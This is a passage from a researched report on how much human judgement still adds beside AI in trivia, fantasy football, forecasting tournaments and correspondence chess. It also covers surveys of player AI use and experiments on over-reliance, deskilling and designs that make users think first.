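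The questions helped too, because the writers targeted known weaknesses of AI and aimed for questions that neither people nor AI could easily answer alone, but where each side's strengths would cover the other's gaps. Even so, the AIs did clearly better than people on 45% of the bonus questions and clearly worse on only 11%. People might contribute even less on ordinary questions, and models newer than those from 2024 and 2025 will also have fewer gaps for people to fill.

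The study didn't randomly assign explanations, confidence figures or AI teammates, so it can't show which of these mattered most. Some participants also had ties to the study. The organisers' list of prize-winning players names one of the paper's authors and two people whom the paper thanks for writing questions.

The follow-up tournament in June 2026 changed two conditions. It allowed photographs, maps and diagrams as clues, according to *QANTA 2026*, an announcement from the Maryland-based research institute TRAILS. Under QANTA's *Human Rules*, a team that looks at the AIs' answers before giving its own earns half the points, so players now have to decide whether the advice is worth asking for.

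## Records from fantasy football, forecasting cups and correspondence chess

Unlike the trivia tournament, most public competitions publish only final scores. But they run for months and test newer models against some of the best players in the world, so they give some idea of how much a person's judgement still adds. In fantasy football, the best managers still beat the chatbots. In forecasting tournaments, the best people and the best bots are about level. In correspondence chess, where the rules allow engines (chess programs far stronger than any human), almost no top player wins a game any more.

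### Seven chatbots and 13 million managers

Reuters analysed nine Fantasy Premier League teams over the first eight rounds of the 2026–27 season. Seven belonged to an experiment by Scout Digital in which chatbots make the decisions. Those seven averaged 499 points, close to the average manager's 502 but about 75 points, or roughly nine a round, behind the average of the top 1,000.

The chatbots made about as few transfers (swaps of players between rounds) as the best managers, but they chose worse captains than the top 1,000. They also left more points on the bench than the typical manager. Only 11 of a squad's 15 players start, and the reserves' points normally don't count. A chatbot can lose points this way by starting the wrong players or by spending too much of its budget on reserves, and the totals don't show which.

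Captaincy is unlikely to explain much of the 75 points. RotoWire's projections for the opening round put the third-best captain only 0.42 points behind the best, and eight mistakes of that size would lose about three points. Captaincy could explain more if the chatbots chose captains well outside the usual favourites, or if the top managers' captains did much better than expected.

Daniel Groos, who built an open-source FPL model called OpenFPL, told Reuters that the hardest thing to predict is whether a player will appear. Labakk, the former champion, sees the same weakness in the models. Misjudging playing time loses points mainly in the captaincy and the line-up, so the results fit their view, although Reuters did not measure playing time separately. Will Thomas, founder of the fantasy sports firm Scoreline.ai, argues that machines are weakest at the start of a season, when they have little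 data on new players. The chatbot teams didn't clearly follow this pattern, as they were level with the average in the first round, ahead of it in the second and just below it by the eighth.

The top 1,000 managers owned more popular players than the average manager did, so their lead doesn't come from unusual picks either. Someone who overrules an AI to be different is therefore not doing what these managers do.

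Seven teams over eight rounds are a small sample, and similar models with identical instructions may well have picked similar squads, so the three-point difference from the average manager is not evidence of a difference in skill. How to interpret the 75-point gap depends on how Reuters chose the top 1,000, which its article doesn't explain. If it took this season's leaders, part of their lead is luck. Even if all 13 million managers were equally skilled, the 1,000 highest totals would average about four standard deviations above the mean, so a standard deviation of only 18 points would produce the whole gap. Totals probably vary more than that, since the choice of captain can change a single round's score by ten points, and this season's leaders would then be even further ahead. Reuters may therefore have chosen managers with strong past records, in which case the gap is good evidence that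 the best people beat these chatbots.

Another human benchmark, the average of 502, includes everyone who plays, even managers who use AI or have stopped looking after their teams. Scout Digital's own control is a single team, Scout Statto, which co-founder Simon Gold runs without AI tools. It won comfortably in 2025–26 but is about level with the chatbots this season. The chatbots have probably improved, since Scout Digital switches to newer versions of each model as they come out, but one person's team over two seasons is too little evidence to tell better models from luck.

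Thomas's company built a model specifically for FPL, and it ranked 67,829th in 2025–26. That put it in the top 0.5% and, for the first time, above Thomas, who has played for over 15 years. The 67,828 managers who finished above it were not necessarily better. If all managers were equally skilled, and the model's expected total were about 2.6 standard deviations above theirs, about that many in a field of 13 million would typically still beat it by luck. The result also covers only one season and one model, and the company sells subscriptions to its analysis.

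Sports forecasters have little room to stand out. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams even, which makes results hard to predict. He discusses a 2010 study of sports forecasts in which a model that used home advantage and each team's record beat a model that used only home advantage by 0.8 percentage points. Prediction markets gained another 0.4 points. If a whole market of bettors adds so little, one fantasy manager's good judgement will take a long time to show in the points.

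### The summer Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament in which people and bots forecast the same questions for about four months. The most points go to those who are closest to the right answer for longest. The questions in summer 2026 included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an EU country or American state would restrict data centres. On 5 September a bot won the Cup for the first time, Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Bots also came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat the entries of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

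On 2 July, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reported that forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning "this summer's Metaculus Cup", the one that ended on 5 September. Robert de Neufville, in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), described the summer Cup as still under way on 22 August, with a bot in first place. The next Cup runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026), so it is a different competition.

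The forecasters may have been right, since an event with a 15% chance happens about one time in seven. A bot's win was 3.3 times as likely if the true chance was 50% as if it was 15%, which is modest evidence that they underrated the bots. They had some reason to be cautious. People had taken the top two places in the spring Cup, ahead of a bot from the startup Preseen, and by early July one of Preseen's bots was only 40th in the summer Cup. Places in the Cup change a lot from season to season. Only two people and two bots from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again when Alexander wrote.

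The Cup's rankings are also hard to interpret because the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and many answer only a few questions. In the spring Cup, a simple bot that Metaculus ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 33rd of 1,130 entrants, but *AI forecasting in 2026* shows that it was also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

Bots don't get bored or forget to update, which helps them in the Cup. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, describes how its agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travel. He estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. Some of the bots' advantage over people may therefore come from research, which a person could get from an AI while still making the final decision.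 De Neufville calls recent tournament results closer to "exhibition results" than to strict head-to-head tests. The Cup's questions also resolve within months, so it can't test forecasts over several years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI startup Mantic, thinks that people are still better at these, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to check.

### Professionals against bots

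Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, FutureEval, between a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and a team of ten bots. In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots answered 297 questions. The Pros answered 99 of these, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus (2026) chose the bot team by results on the questions only bots answered, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the 99. Each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts, or an average for numerical questions.

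Metaculus calculates a team's head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question by dividing the probability the team gave the actual outcome by the probability the other team gave it, then multiplying the natural logarithm of the result by 100. If the Pros gave the actual outcome 70%, a score of −20 for the bots means they gave it about 57%, and −1.25 means they gave it about 69%.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
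|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is calculated from his p-value of 0.935. The result is a statistical tie, but the interval is wide enough that either team could be several points better. The jump between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much clearer than any difference between the last two seasons.

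Individual Pros did better against individual bots than the team scores suggest. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. Combining forecasts also helps bots, but only if the bots are good. In summer, a team of the top ten bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The spring figures allow a rough estimate of how much the Pros would add to the bots. The interval for that season implies that the two teams' scores typically differed by about 18 points on a question, roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome 70% and giving it 58%. Under a logarithmic score, the average of two probabilities always scores at least as well as the midpoint of their separate scores, and the gain grows with the disagreement. For a difference of 18 points, the gain is about 0.4 points. The average of the two teams' forecasts would therefore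 have scored about 0.2 points below the Pros and one point above the bots. Adding ten professionals to the ten best bots would have improved the score by about as much as raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 69% to 70%.

This estimate treats every question as yes-or-no and covers only a fixed average. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that Pros use language models too, so the comparison doesn't measure people without AI. If Pros use the models heavily, the tie means that their own judgement adds little to them. If they hardly use them, unaided people can still match the bots, and people and bots might have more to offer each other.

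### ForecastBench and the market price

ForecastBench, the benchmark from which Byun and Wilder took their forecasts, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions, called "market questions", come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41 in a test of equal accuracy. It also became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

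The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in July 2024, and it acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the different questions becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that these forecasters had worked largely alone and with minimal updating, although discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. The company has an interest in the result, but its description of the data is fair. On market questions, the human score rests on only 57 resolved questions from one round. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

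Good Judgment also pointed out that one model's forecasts had correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for each of these questions, and Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* the score a forecaster would get by submitting that price unchanged. The benchmark's index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), adjusted for question difficulty. Higher scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores about 50.

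| Forecast on market questions | Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's own models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| Benchmark's own models, with the market price | 68.1 |
| Market price submitted unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Seeing the price improved the models' scores by about 16 points, but they would have done better still by copying it. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market's price on the day forecasts were due, which was slightly more accurate than the older price the forecasters saw. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for testing so many at once. The superforecasters and Cassi AI's system came closest to beating it. They were already the subject of the public argument, so it is reasonable to test them without that correction, and both then beat the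 price.

The superforecasters used the price too. One wrote that the market's 36% seemed "about right". On the 57 questions their Brier score was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. Anyone could have matched most of their accuracy by copying the price, and their own contribution was the difference between the two scores. So a hobbyist who enters a question that already has a market price should judge both their own forecast and an AI's by whether they improve on that price.

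Forecasters who improve on a good market price usually do so by a small margin. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market trackers. Before the cut of September 2025, Good Judgment's superforecasters stayed at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. If the market's figure was 92%, their Brier score for that question was 0.0064 better than the market's. A wrong forecast of 100% would have scored 1, the worst possible.

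### 126 draws

The International Correspondence Chess Federation's 33rd world championship final began in November 2022. Each of the 17 players played all the others, for a total of 136 games. When the final ended in August 2025, 126 games had been drawn (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The only ten wins followed the sudden death of A. S. Dronov, a former world champion. The ten players who gained these wins had drawn all their other games, and they shared the title. The other six must have drawn with Dronov, presumably before he died, and their results differed from the champions' only in that game.

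None of the 126 games was won by outplaying an opponent, so the true rate of decisive games is probably below about 2.4%. At that rate, a player would have one decisive game, won or lost, about every two or three finals.

Correspondence chess players used to win largely because their opponents made mistakes that engines now prevent. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won a North American event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses, but he won his world title with only two more, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. When he checked his old games with modern engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them.

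For some years, Edwards could still beat opponents who had engines because he did better research. In a game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, he reached a position that a 2014 opening book had analysed. The book gave only one continuation, which wins a pawn and leads to an endgame with queens and opposite-coloured bishops. Engines of the time rated it highly because of the extra pawn, but the defender can hold a draw by blocking the dark squares. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different, winning endgame. The win was too many moves ahead for the engines to find by calculation.

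In a 2017 tournament, Edwards beat Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, with a new 12th move he had prepared before the game. The move appears to lose a piece, both at first glance and to an engine that searches only a few moves ahead. Edwards calls the idea "human inspired and computer confirmed". He chose where to look, and the engine checked whether the idea worked. In both games he used the engine for research and made his own contribution before he had to choose a move. He picked these games to illustrate his point, though, and doesn't say how often such research failed.

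He gives two reasons why this became harder. First, most players can now afford powerful computers, databases of millions of games, records of every opening move that other players have analysed, and perfect solutions for endgames with up to seven pieces. Second, the engines have changed since about 2021. Older programs mostly searched through enormous numbers of move sequences. Leela and Stockfish 16 use neural networks to evaluate positions, so they can often identify a promising endgame long before they can calculate a win.

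Edwards thinks people's main remaining hope is to make slow plans in positions with locked pawns. He tried this against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final, hoping to lure one of Black's pawns forward and then break through on the other side of the board. By his count, it took 37 moves to make the pawn advance to b5. Forcing it one square further would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, enough for a player to claim a draw. He tried another plan, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

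When both sides in correspondence chess use strong engines, almost any sensible play is likely to end in a draw, even if a player always submits the engine's first choice. A careful player who catches the engine's rare mistakes would therefore have nearly the same record as someone who never checks, so the draws don't prove that the players contribute nothing. To tell the two apart, the organisers would need to enter an engine without a human player.

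The top players seem to be losing interest. Organisers could not find 17 qualified players willing to enter the 34th final, which began with 15 in December 2024. Tani proposed postponing the 35th. But entries to the federation's norm tournaments, where players work towards titles, rose from 1,023 in 2023 to 1,086 in 2024. Entries to the top five classes rose by 74.5% while those to the bottom five fell by 29.6%, and Tani could not explain why.

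### Who did the work behind a score

A league table lists each entrant as a person or a bot, but people and AI may share the work behind either kind of entry. The people who came third and fourth in the summer Cup may have written every forecast themselves or adjusted an AI's numbers by a few points. Bots also depend on judgements that people make before the questions arrive. Liang decided how his bot should work, and Scout Digital wrote its chatbots' instructions. In a survey of Metaculus's autumn 2025 bot tournament, 66% of the winning developers said they checked their bots' records by hand for mistakes.

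Stories about betting profits are even less informative because people mostly hear about the winners. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history, yet his firm's bots finished outside the top five in the summer Cup. He told Alexander that he could not repeat the gain because his AI had already made the easy profits and rivals with similar programs were competing for the rest. Hobbyists who place small bets with an AI's help are now partly betting against such programs.

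A fantasy manager who knows exactly who made each choice would still need a long record to learn what their own judgement is worth. Suppose that when the manager overrules an AI's choice of captain, their own pick scores one point more on average, and that the gap between the two players' scores has a standard deviation of six points. The manager would need 144 such disagreements for an average gain of one point to be two standard errors above zero. At ten disagreements a season, that would take more than 14 seasons.

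## What players say and what usage data show

Pollsters have asked players how they divide the work with an AI, which final scores don't show, and two AI companies have studied what people type into their chat assistants. Several recent experiments have tested how relying on an AI affects a player's own ability and confidence, which neither the polls nor the company studies show.

### Surveys of players and bettors

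In August 2025 Virgin Media O2, a British phone and broadband company, announced that 66% of fantasy football players planned to use AI to help manage their team that season. The share was 79% among those aged 25 to 34 and 35% among those aged 65 and over. Players would use it to pick their starting eleven (34%), help choose a captain (31%) and help with transfers (31%). Yet 65% believed AI takes the fun out of the game, and 57% saw it as outright cheating.

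If these percentages all describe the same respondents, at least 31% planned to use AI while believing it takes the fun out of the game (66 + 65 − 100), and at least 23% planned to use it while regarding it as cheating. The company did not publish the number of respondents or the wording of its questions, so the survey is better evidence that players have mixed feelings than of how many use AI.

American players seem less troubled. Qlik, which sells data analytics software, commissioned the polling firm Censuswide to survey 1,000 US fantasy football players in the first week of August 2025. According to Qlik's *31% of Fantasy Football Fans Would Let AI Run Their Team*, about two-thirds already used AI to make decisions for their teams, and 72% trusted it to help guide those decisions. Only 13% thought using it was cheating, while 44% worried it would erase competitive advantages. Part of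 the gap between 13% and 57% may come from the wording of the questions, which Qlik didn't publish either.

YouGov surveyed British people who had placed a bet in the past year, excluding those who only played the lottery. Sixteen per cent had used AI to help with a gambling decision, which included choosing a bookmaker as well as choosing a team to back. Among those aged 18 to 34, the share was 33%. The pollster Angus Reid surveyed fantasy players and bettors for FSGA (2026), the trade association for fantasy sports companies in the US and Canada, and found that 25% of the two groups combined used AI tools to inform their decisions.

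| Survey | Respondents | Share | What the share describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virgin Media O2, August 2025 | Fantasy football players, number unpublished | 66% | Planned to use AI to help manage their team |
| Qlik, August 2025 | 1,000 US fantasy football players | About two-thirds | Already used AI to make team decisions |
| YouGov, undated | British bettors, number unpublished | 16% | Had used AI for a gambling decision in the past year |
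| FSGA, May–June 2026 | 993 fantasy players and bettors | 25% | Use AI tools to inform their decisions |

The table doesn't show that use fell between 2025 and 2026, because the pollsters asked different people about different things. Even the 25% may be too high, because 450 of the 993 respondents used prediction markets, and such people probably use AI more than other bettors. Angus Reid deliberately recruited extra prediction market users, and the association doesn't explain how it adjusted for them. Leger's *Sports Betting Gets Smarter as Fans Turn to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,521 Canadians and 1,004 Americans, reported that 16% to 17% of Canada's regular AI bettors planned to use prediction markets for the season's big events, compared with 2% or less of those who bet without AI.

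None of these surveys shows how often AI makes the final decision. YouGov came closest by asking about research and tips separately, and bettors were almost as willing to consider AI for tips or predictions (31%) as for researching odds or statistics (35%). In Qlik's survey, 31% would let AI manage their team completely, though far fewer may ever do so.

### Two managers

Nic Carter, a venture capitalist, boasted online that he spent no time on fantasy football because an AI agent did "literally everything", including drafting players, signing free agents and choosing each week's starters. A writer for the sports site Defector mocked him at length and worked out that his team had won one game and lost three. The writer suspected that the agent merely repeated the fantasy app's own projections, which would make it little different from autodraft, the long-standing option of letting the app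 choose the squad.

We can't judge the agent from its record, since a manager with an even chance of winning each week would do that badly or worse 31% of the time. The writer's better argument was that the fun is in picking your own players, and anybody who doesn't enjoy that can leave the league. Carter had called his league a "social obligation", so he may have wanted to keep his place among friends without doing the work. But that left his opponents playing against a program instead of him.

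Marcus Adebayo, the London manager who lets Gemini do the groundwork and picks the team himself, calls the AI a co-pilot. He told Reuters that this works brilliantly as long as you admit that when things go wrong, "it's usually because you grabbed the controls". If he is right, his own changes tend to cost him points and he would score more by relying on the AI more, but he still picks the team.

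A writer for the sports site OutKick worked in a similar way when he drafted his fantasy American football team. In *I Used ChatGPT To Help Draft My Fantasy Football Team* (2025), he describes asking narrow questions, such as whether the third round was too early for a particular quarterback, and getting 250 words of analysis in seconds. ChatGPT also suggested a quarterback who was out for the year after surgery and a kicker who was no longer in the league. The writer knew enough to ignore both, but a manager who used ChatGPT as a decision substitute and copied every answer would have wasted two picks.

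### What players want from the game

In the Virgin Media O2 survey, 41% of the people who planned to use AI wanted more points, 40% wanted to save time and 34% wanted less stress over decisions. An AI that takes over the decision serves all three aims. In FSGA's survey, 43% of the fantasy players and bettors who did not use AI said they preferred to make their own decisions, which was the most common reason.

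Many people also enjoy the work that comes before a decision. The Siena Research Institute surveyed 3,084 Americans online in February 2026 (Legal Sports Report, *Poll*). According to its *American Sports Fanship Survey* (2026), 92% of bettors bet because it is fun and exciting, and 85% because they enjoy researching statistics on players and teams. Also, 85% thought they could make money. A research aid takes over part of what people who like the research enjoy, even if it leaves every choice to them.

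Players also value the social side of the game. Jake O'Donnell, a long-time FPL player, complained in BBC Newsbeat's *Is AI taking the fun out of fantasy football* that AI "ruins the banter a little bit" because people who know nothing suddenly do well. Teasing a friend about a terrible captain only works if the friend made the choice. Dani Gonçalves, who co-created a fantasy game for the Women's Super League, disagreed. She sees little difference between following a chatbot and following a podcaster, and thinks players who use AI to dig through statistics may be more engaged than those who pick at random. Her comparison is fair for advice that a manager weighs up, and it applies equally to a manager who copies a podcaster's team every week.

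These motives explain why relying on AI can be a loss even when the score improves. Someone who hires an accountant wants a correct tax return and loses nothing by having someone else prepare it. But a fantasy manager's points have almost no value outside the game and matter to the manager mainly as a record of good calls. If an AI makes the calls, the manager gets a better score that no longer measures anything they did. Whether following advice counts as over-reliance therefore depends on what the player wants. Someone who plays only to beat a colleague loses nothing by copying, but someone who plays for the satisfaction of being right can lose that satisfaction even if the advice is always correct.

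### What chat logs show

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied use of the consumer versions of ChatGPT up to July 2025. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, and they used a model to label the messages so that no researcher had to read them. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports a sample of 1.5 million conversations, about 70% of them unrelated to work. It classes 49% of messages as Asking, 40% as Doing and 11% as Expressing, a category that covers personal reflection and play.

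The labels don't separate using ChatGPT for research from letting it decide, so this result doesn't establish that people mostly want an adviser. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which applied the same scheme to a public collection of chats, prints the labelling model's instructions. They define Asking as looking for facts or guidance to know more or choose better, and Doing as giving ChatGPT a task to carry out. "Which striker takes the most shots?" and "Who should I captain?" are therefore both Asking, although the manager may copy the answer to the second. "Pick my team" would probably count as Doing.

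The study's topic labels allow a rough split of the 49%. Messages seeking information made up about 21% of the total, and around 90% of those were Asking. Practical guidance made up about 28%, of which around 70% were Asking. So roughly 19% of all messages were requests for facts and 20% were requests for guidance, which includes tutoring as well as advice on a choice. Counting only guidance, the share that concerned an actual decision is below that 20%, but some requests for facts also inform decisions, and the labels don't distinguish them.

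In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and McCain, both at Anthropic, and two colleagues from outside the company looked more directly for people handing over their judgement, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One model screened out plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest none, mild, moderate or severe on three questions: whether the conversation could distort the user's beliefs, whether the user was leaving moral judgements to the AI, and whether the user was leaving it value-laden decisions or actions. The ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is a loose test on a four-level scale.

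Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was severe on each question. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those on software. In 0.018% of conversations, or about 270, the model detected signs that users had acted against their own values, such as regret at having sent a message the AI wrote. Users gave a thumbs-up to moderate and severe conversations more often than to others, so asking people whether they liked an AI's help is a poor way to find out whether it took over too much.

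Pastimes barely affect these figures, because Sharma and colleagues rate help with low-stakes tasks as "none" and asking for direction on a minor decision as "mild". A fantasy football manager who copied Claude's choice of captain 38 times a season would add almost nothing to the 8%, even if he was unhappy with himself for doing it.

Logs also contain the request and the reply but seldom the final decision. When someone asks for a captain, the log doesn't show whether they had already chosen one or whether they took the advice. Nor does it cover help from other programs, such as the subscription app Fantasy Football Hub, which had about 59,000 paying members when Newsbeat reported on it. Surveys can reach those players, but the answers depend on memory and honesty. Players whose friends call AI cheating have a reason to deny using it, and those who talked a choice over with a chatbot may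 not know whose choice it was. The organisers of the trivia tournament recorded players' first choices and final decisions, but pollsters and AI companies don't.

### Playing without the AI afterwards

The best evidence on how AI help affects a hobbyist's skill comes from chess. For *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, Stefanos Poulidis, then a doctoral student at the business school INSEAD, and two colleagues recruited 216 chess club members to train on an app for 12 weeks. Everyone played against an engine set to their level. The app alerted all players when a position contained an important opportunity, without revealing the move, and explained afterwards what they had missed. A randomly chosen group also had a button that showed the best move at any time.

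Players with the AI help button did better in training games but learned less. *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* (INSEAD Knowledge) reports that their unaided performance improved by 30%, compared with 64% for players without the button. Players with the button asked for help about five times a game in the first week and 11 times in the last. They also played 24% fewer training games, and many said pressing the button made training less rewarding. If learning were proportional to games played, playing less would have cut the 64% improvement to about 49%, so most of the shortfall probably came from how they trained.

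Players overused the button even though they knew its limits. One told the researchers that it wouldn't help against humans later, Knowledge at Wharton reports. Strong players overused it as much as weak ones, although more motivated players lost less. The gap between the groups was still there when the researchers tested players again weeks after the training. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that when the researchers asked the group with the button how they would like to train in future, the most popular answer, at 40%, was with no tips at all. She adds that both groups improved more than club members who hadn't used the app. The experiment is therefore evidence against help on demand, but it doesn't show that training with an AI is worse than training without one.

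Shorter experiments have found similar losses with chat assistants. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar, then removed the AI without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three, and the others solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, so weak participants could stay in the AI group by copying its answers. The second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, instead screened them with a test taken before the AI appeared, and the gap was smaller, at 71% for AI users and 77% for the others. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

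How people used the AI seemed to affect how well they did later. In the second experiment, 61% reported using it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people with no AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the answer-seekers may have cared less, though the groups had done about equally well beforehand.

Glessmer objects that participants were paid the same however well they did, so those who had lost their assistant had little reason to try. That may explain some of the skipped problems. The experiment also tested people only minutes after they lost the AI. Flat pay is a less likely explanation in schools. The 2026 review of such trials in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* describes an experiment with roughly 1,000 high-school students in which those with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better in practice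 and 17% worse in a later exam without it.

A correspondence chess player who will always have an engine may not mind getting worse at playing without one. But people need some skill of their own to notice when an AI is wrong, as the OutKick writer did with the injured quarterback. A manager who stops following team news because the assistant does it will gradually become less able to correct its mistakes.

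### Confidence and "I don't know"

Relying on an AI can also make people overconfident. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from offloading, in which people use a tool such as a calculator for one step and keep reasoning themselves. In their first experiment, 359 people answered seven puzzles designed to prompt a quick wrong answer. Two-thirds could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others.

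People without AI answered 45.8% of questions correctly. With the AI available, people got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. This figure overstates how often people deferred to the AI, because many would have given the same wrong answer anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

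The AI was right about half the time, so people who had it averaged about 51%, slightly better than those without it. Their confidence rose more, from 65% to 77%, which left them overconfident by about 26 points, compared with about 20 without the AI. In a later experiment, paying people for right answers and giving them immediate feedback made them more willing to overrule the AI, but its wrong answers still lowered their accuracy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes another experiment in which people's confidence followed the confidence the AI expressed and stayed high after the AI was removed.

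Trivia players need to recognise when they don't know an answer, because a wrong one can cost points. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that the AI in the study, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could ask the AI declined 6% of the time.

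In another experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Answering pays on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI declined 2% of the questions, got about 17% right and lost an average of about 6 cents a question. People without it declined 21%, got about a third right and lost an average of between 1 and 3 cents a question. Average confidence was 74 out of 100 with AI and 38 without.

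These participants weren't necessarily foolish, since chatbots are usually right about films and nothing marked these questions as exceptions. GPT-5.5 and two other models from 2026 often answered all but the hardest of them correctly, so relying on a chatbot would win points on most trivia questions today. But the fourth study suggests that people can be swayed by advice they didn't ask for. When the AI's answer appeared on the screen unrequested, the share who declined fell from 35% to 1% without money at stake, and from 39% to 7% with it. Players can find out whether they know an answer by keeping the AI's answer out of sight until they have decided.

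## How assistants are built and instructed to leave the choice with the user

Users need discipline to put off looking at an AI's answer, but a designer can build the delay into the program. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, along with other changes to how an assistant presents its advice, mostly on tasks very different from recreational forecasting.

### Making people think first

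Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but it failed to identify the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, and some of them also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Others had to give their own answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or press a button to get it. Buçinca and colleagues call these last three designs "cognitive forcing functions" because they push people to think before they read the suggestion. The remaining participants had no AI.

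| Share who removed the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right (calculated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. Both figures include people who would have made the same mistake alone, but the drop is good evidence that over-reliance fell. Overall accuracy across the meals hardly changed, apparently because people also rejected more of the good advice. Someone who copied the AI every time would have scored 75%, and people in this experiment lost more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice.

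None of the forcing designs did significantly better than the others, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a 30-second wait.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the average ratings only partly support this. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64), but their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system frequently were not significantly lower. People who trusted or liked their system less did tend to do better when the AI was wrong, possibly because noticing the AI's mistakes led them both to overrule it and to like it less.

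The forcing designs may suit hobbyists better than most people. When the AI was wrong, the designs raised the share of answers that got both the ingredient and its best replacement right from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. But the two groups improved about equally at spotting the ingredient, so the difference between them is not firmly established.

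### Questions, reasons and stated confidence

Chat assistants often produce long pieces of work, so newer studies test ways to make people examine them. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI wrote a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, and some had to do both.

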